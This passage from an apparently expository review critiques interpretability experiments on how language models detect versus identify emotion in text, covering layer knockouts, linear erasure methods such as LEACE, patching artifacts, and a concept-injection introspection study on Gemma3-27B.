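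| Model (layers) | Attention, keyword-rich | Attention, keyword-free | Feed-forward, keyword-rich | Feed-forward, keyword-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct (16) | 1 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base (16) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct (32) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B base (32) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct (42) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B base (42) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

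The paper's text lists 13 critical attention layers for keyword-free texts in the first model, but its table lists 12. Replacing a layer's output with random noise instead of zeros produced the same pattern, but with more critical layers.

Keeman concludes that identifying an emotion without keywords depends on most of a small model's layers, while keywords provide a shortcut. But the same counts could arise if the layers processed both sets the same way and the keyword-free vignettes had a weaker signal. In the artificial representation used earlier, if the category component is 6 for keyword-rich texts and 3 for keyword-free ones, and a knockout halves both, eight-way accuracy falls from 100% to 92% on the keyword-rich texts and from 92% to 55% on the keyword-free ones. By Keeman's threshold, the layer is critical only for the keyword-free texts, although the knockout weakened both signals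 by the same proportion.

The damage may not be specific to emotion either. A loss of 91.7% leaves the model with at most 8.3% accuracy on the vignettes, which is no better than guessing among eight labels. Without layer 9, the model may be unable to follow the prompt at all. Repeating the knockouts with the same prompt format but a different task, such as naming the topic of a text, would test this.

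A control task would also help explain the difference between small and large models. Keeman suggests that larger models spread emotion processing over more layers, so no single layer is essential. However, one layer of 42 usually contributes a smaller share of a model's computation than one of 16, so larger models may tolerate the loss of a layer better on many tasks.

The knockout experiments only measured identification, comparing it between sets of texts, so none of them can separate detection from identification. Keeman could have used the 96 neutral texts to measure detection under the same knockouts. If removing layer 9 had destroyed identification but left detection intact, that would have been much stronger evidence for two mechanisms than any of the probe scores.

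### Where the models attend

Keeman also examined which tokens the models attend to from the final colon. They attended most to the marker that begins the text, followed by punctuation, the labels "joy" and "sadness" in the worked examples, and the word "emotions" in the prompt. The pattern was the same for both sets of texts. Keeman concluded that the difference between detection and identification lies in what the residual stream contains, not in where the models attend.

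The measurement does not fully support this conclusion, because attention weights show how much a token contributes but not what information it contributes. Information about the vignette can reach the residual stream at the final colon only through attention, but it could come from tokens with small attention weights, or the model could first collect it at an intermediate token, such as the punctuation after the text.

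Another of Keeman's analyses did find that some attention heads, the separate units within an attention sublayer, gave different shares of their attention to emotion keywords in the two sets. These heads were in layers 6–12 of Llama-3.2-1B, 12–18 of Llama-3-8B and 16–28 of Gemma-2-9B. Keeman says this sensitivity starts at roughly the depth where detection peaks, but in the two larger models it starts much later. Detection peaks at layer 3 or 4 in Llama-3-8B and at layer 4 or 5 in Gemma-2-9B.

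Other intervention studies have also focused on which emotion a model identifies or expresses. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that affect how likely a model is to give a particular emotion as its answer. An average of 251 features per model, mostly in middle and late layers, accounted for much of the effect. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* located the neurons and attention heads that drive six emotions in a model's writing. Adjusting them made a three-billion-parameter Llama model express the chosen emotion over 99% of the time, without a prompt asking for it. Both studies examined how models name or express particular emotions, so they don't show whether a model needs the same components to detect that text is emotional.

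### How linear erasure works

Linear erasure removes information from the activations so that a linear probe can't recover it. Researchers can then see what the model can no longer do.

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection in 2020. The researcher trains a linear probe with weights *w*, then removes the part of every activation vector *x* that lies along *w*:

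$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The researcher then trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until new probes perform at chance. This method can remove many directions, especially when there are few texts and each probe partly fits noise. Some of those directions may contain information unrelated to emotion.

LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the repetition. It relies on a mathematical result: if every class has the same average activation, no linear probe can predict the class better than one that ignores the activations, by any standard measure of training loss. LEACE therefore makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, such as emotional and neutral, the formula is

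$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-m)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where *δ* is the difference between the two class averages, *m* is the average of all the activations, and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. Erasing the distinction between emotional and neutral takes one direction. Erasing the distinctions among eight emotions takes up to seven.

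The guarantee holds for the averages used in the formula, but a small dataset gives poor estimates of them. Suppose the artificial representation has a shared component of 4 and a category component of 4, and a researcher estimates the detection direction from 160 emotional and 160 neutral texts. With 200 noisy dimensions, erasing this direction lowers the detection AUROC of a new probe with unlimited training data only from 0.999 to about 0.85. With 2,048, the AUROC stays at about 0.99. The covariance matrix is even harder to estimate because it has about 2.1 million distinct entries for Llama-3.2-1B. A researcher therefore needs to check on new texts that the erasure worked before drawing conclusions from what the model can still do.

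Even perfect linear erasure can leave the information in a form that the model can use. Erasing the shared component leaves neutral texts at the centre of the emotional ones, where the nonlinear detector described earlier can still distinguish them with an AUROC above 0.95. A transformer's later layers are also nonlinear and could apply a similar rule. They could also recover the information from tokens that the researcher left unchanged.

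### A patch can create its own effect

A researcher can also patch a direction instead of erasing it, by copying only a text's position along that direction into another run. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that this can make the model appear to use a direction it doesn't normally use, even though it seems more precise than copying the whole vector.

Suppose that direction *c* differs between emotional and neutral texts, but later layers ignore it. Another direction, *d*, strongly affects the model's answer, but its reading is always zero on ordinary texts. A researcher tests the direction halfway between them:

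$$v = \frac{c+d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

An emotional text has a reading of 4 along *c*, so its position along *v* is 4/√2, or about 2.8. A neutral text is at zero. Copying the emotional text's position along *v* into the neutral run adds 2*c* + 2*d* to the activations. The 2*d* changes the model's answer, so *v* seems to be the direction the model uses to detect emotion, even though *c* has no effect on the answer and no ordinary text has any reading along *d*.

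Copying the whole vector reveals the error, because it adds 4*c*, leaves *d* at zero and doesn't change the answer. A direction is therefore suspect if copying it alone has a larger effect than copying the full activation. Erasure can go wrong in the same way, because removing *v* from the emotional text moves its reading along *d* from 0 to −2. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, and smaller when they calculate a direction from the averages of real texts, because that direction would include little of *d*.

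### The two-way erasure experiment

Testing Keeman's claim requires erasing the shared component and measuring both detection and identification, then erasing the category component and measuring both again. If researchers measure them with probes on the altered activations, they learn almost nothing about the model. The table shows what happens in the artificial representation with a shared component of 4 and a category component of 2.

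| Component erased | Detection AUROC | Identification AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.935 |
| Shared | 0.51 | 0.935 |
| Category | 0.998 | 0.5 |

This is a perfect double dissociation, but no model computed the vectors that produce it. The two components are perpendicular, so erasing one can't affect a probe that reads the other.

The useful measurements come from the model's own answers after the erasure. For detection, the model would classify each text by whether something emotionally significant happens in it. For identification, it would choose among the eight emotions for each emotional text, with no neutral option. Recording the probability of each possible answer, rather than only the chosen one, would give an AUROC for both tasks.

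A researcher could estimate the directions from five of the six topics in Keeman's larger set and test the model on the remaining one, rotating through all six. The experiment would also need milder texts to keep detection below its ceiling. The erasure should cover every token of the text and every layer from a chosen depth onward, because later attention layers could otherwise restore the erased information.

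Removing anything from the activations can harm a model, so each result needs to be compared with the effect of removing random directions. The shared component takes up one direction and the category component up to seven, so each needs its own control that removes the same number of random directions and changes the activations by the same amount. Testing the model on an unrelated task would reveal any general damage.

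*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) used random controls of this kind to test two sides of empathy in a model's replies: cognitive (recognising what someone feels) and affective (responding with feeling). In most cases, removing a direction for empathy made no practical difference. In a Gemma model, removing the direction for recognition lowered the cognitive score by 0.40 more than removing random directions did, and the affective score by 0.24 more. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (95% interval 0.07 to 0.26). Scores from a separate classifier showed a clearer contrast, but its affective scores stayed at their ceiling, which could have hidden a drop.

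For emotion, different accounts of the model predict different results from the two erasures:

| Account | Shared component erased | Category component erased |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses each component for one task | Only detection falls | Only identification falls |
| Identification builds on detection | Both fall | Only identification falls |
| The model infers that a text is emotional from the particular emotion | Neither falls | Both fall |

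Keeman describes identification as mapping detected emotion onto specific labels. Taken literally, this means identification depends on detection, so losing detection should harm identification too (the account in the second row). A double dissociation would be evidence against this two-stage sequence, but it would support Keeman's broader claim that detection and identification are separable.

A double dissociation in the model's answers would show that later layers use different information for the two tasks, but a single earlier layer could still have written both components. To test this, researchers would knock out each attention and feed-forward sublayer in turn, then measure how far emotional texts lie from neutral ones along the shared direction and how far they lie from one another along the category directions. If some sublayers affected only the shared distance and others only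 the category distances, the model would be computing the two components separately.

Keido Labs announced a version of Gemma with its supposed emotion-detection circuits suppressed. This model would provide something close to half of the erasure experiment, but it does not appear to have been released by December 2026. Its name, "Alexithymic Gemma", comes from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, which sounds more like a loss of identification than of detection. Keido Labs planned to judge the model's behaviour with clinical scoring criteria. To test Keeman's claim, it would also need to measure identification after suppressing detection, and build a second model with identification suppressed.

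### Detecting and identifying injected concepts

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a more complete set of interventions on a different pair of abilities: noticing that something has been added to a model's activations (detection) and naming the added concept (identification). The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread", then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

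Most of the experiments used Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. To build a vector for each of 500 concepts, the researchers took the model's activation on a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words. They injected a concept by adding four times its vector to the residual stream at layer 37. They told the model in its instructions that an injection would take place on half the trials. Another language model judged the answers.

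The model detected about 39% of injections and never reported one when there was none. To measure identification separately, the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, then let the model finish the sentence. It named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Sometimes a concept seemed to influence the model without being detected. After an injection of "irony", for example, the model denied noticing anything but said that it felt like a character in a philosophical joke.

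Detection worked best when the researchers injected the concept in the middle layers, but identification kept improving as they moved the injection towards the final layers. This makes sense if detecting an injection takes several further layers of computation, while the concept can be identified almost directly from the added vector.

The feed-forward sublayer at layer 45, about 70% of the way through the model, mattered most for detection. Replacing its output with the average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only sublayer whose activations significantly raised detection when copied into a run without an injection. Removing whole attention layers had little effect.

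The researchers then broke the feed-forward computations down into features and found two groups that contribute to detection. "Evidence carriers", which are most common just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. They suppress "gate" features in layers 45 to 61, which otherwise push the model to answer "no". When the researchers reset features to the values they have without an injection, detection fell by much more than identification:

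| Features reset | Detection before and after | Identification before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gate features | 39.5% to 10.1% | 57.7% to 46.2% |
| About 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% to 13.8% | 57.7% to 38.3% |

Resetting the gates removed about 74% of detection but only 20% of identification. The researchers concluded that the two abilities depend on largely distinct mechanisms that overlap weakly. Neither score started near its maximum, so a ceiling effect could not have hidden a loss of identification, whereas one might have hidden a loss of detection in Keeman's scores.

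The contrast is partly due to how the researchers chose the gates. They picked the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "no" and away from "yes", so resetting them was likely to change a yes-or-no answer. The identification test skips that answer because the researchers supply the "yes" themselves. The gates may therefore control whether the model reports an injection more than whether it registers one. The evidence carriers come earlier in the process, and resetting them also reduced identification by a third.

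The study also concentrated on detection. It describes in detail features that matter more for detection than for identification, but it does not describe features whose removal stops the model from naming the concept while leaving detection intact. Some behavioural evidence suggests that identification can fail while detection still works. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald found in 2026 that models can notice an injection and then name the wrong concept.

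One of the study's tests would be worth repeating for emotion. The researchers calculated the average difference between the vectors for concepts that the model usually detected and those it usually missed. They then swapped the concepts' positions along this direction and, separately, swapped everything else in the vectors. For the easily detected concepts, swapping the position reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping the rest reduced it to 44.4%, so detection depended on more than one direction. In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected an injection both when the researchers moved the activations from one concept towards the other and when they moved them the opposite way. Linear erasure could miss a detector that responds to movement in both directions.

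These results make it more plausible that a language model could have partly separate mechanisms for detecting something and identifying it, but they don't show that models process emotion this way. An injected concept doesn't fit the rest of the input, whereas grief in a vignette is part of the text's meaning. The easier task also differed, since Gemma named injected concepts more often than it detected them, while Keeman's probes detected emotion better than they identified it.

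Gemma3-27B could tell trials with an injection from trials without one only after further training. The base version reported an injection on 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as on trials with one. Keeman's probes detected emotion almost perfectly even in base models, so that result probably doesn't depend on the mechanism that Gemma uses to report injected concepts.
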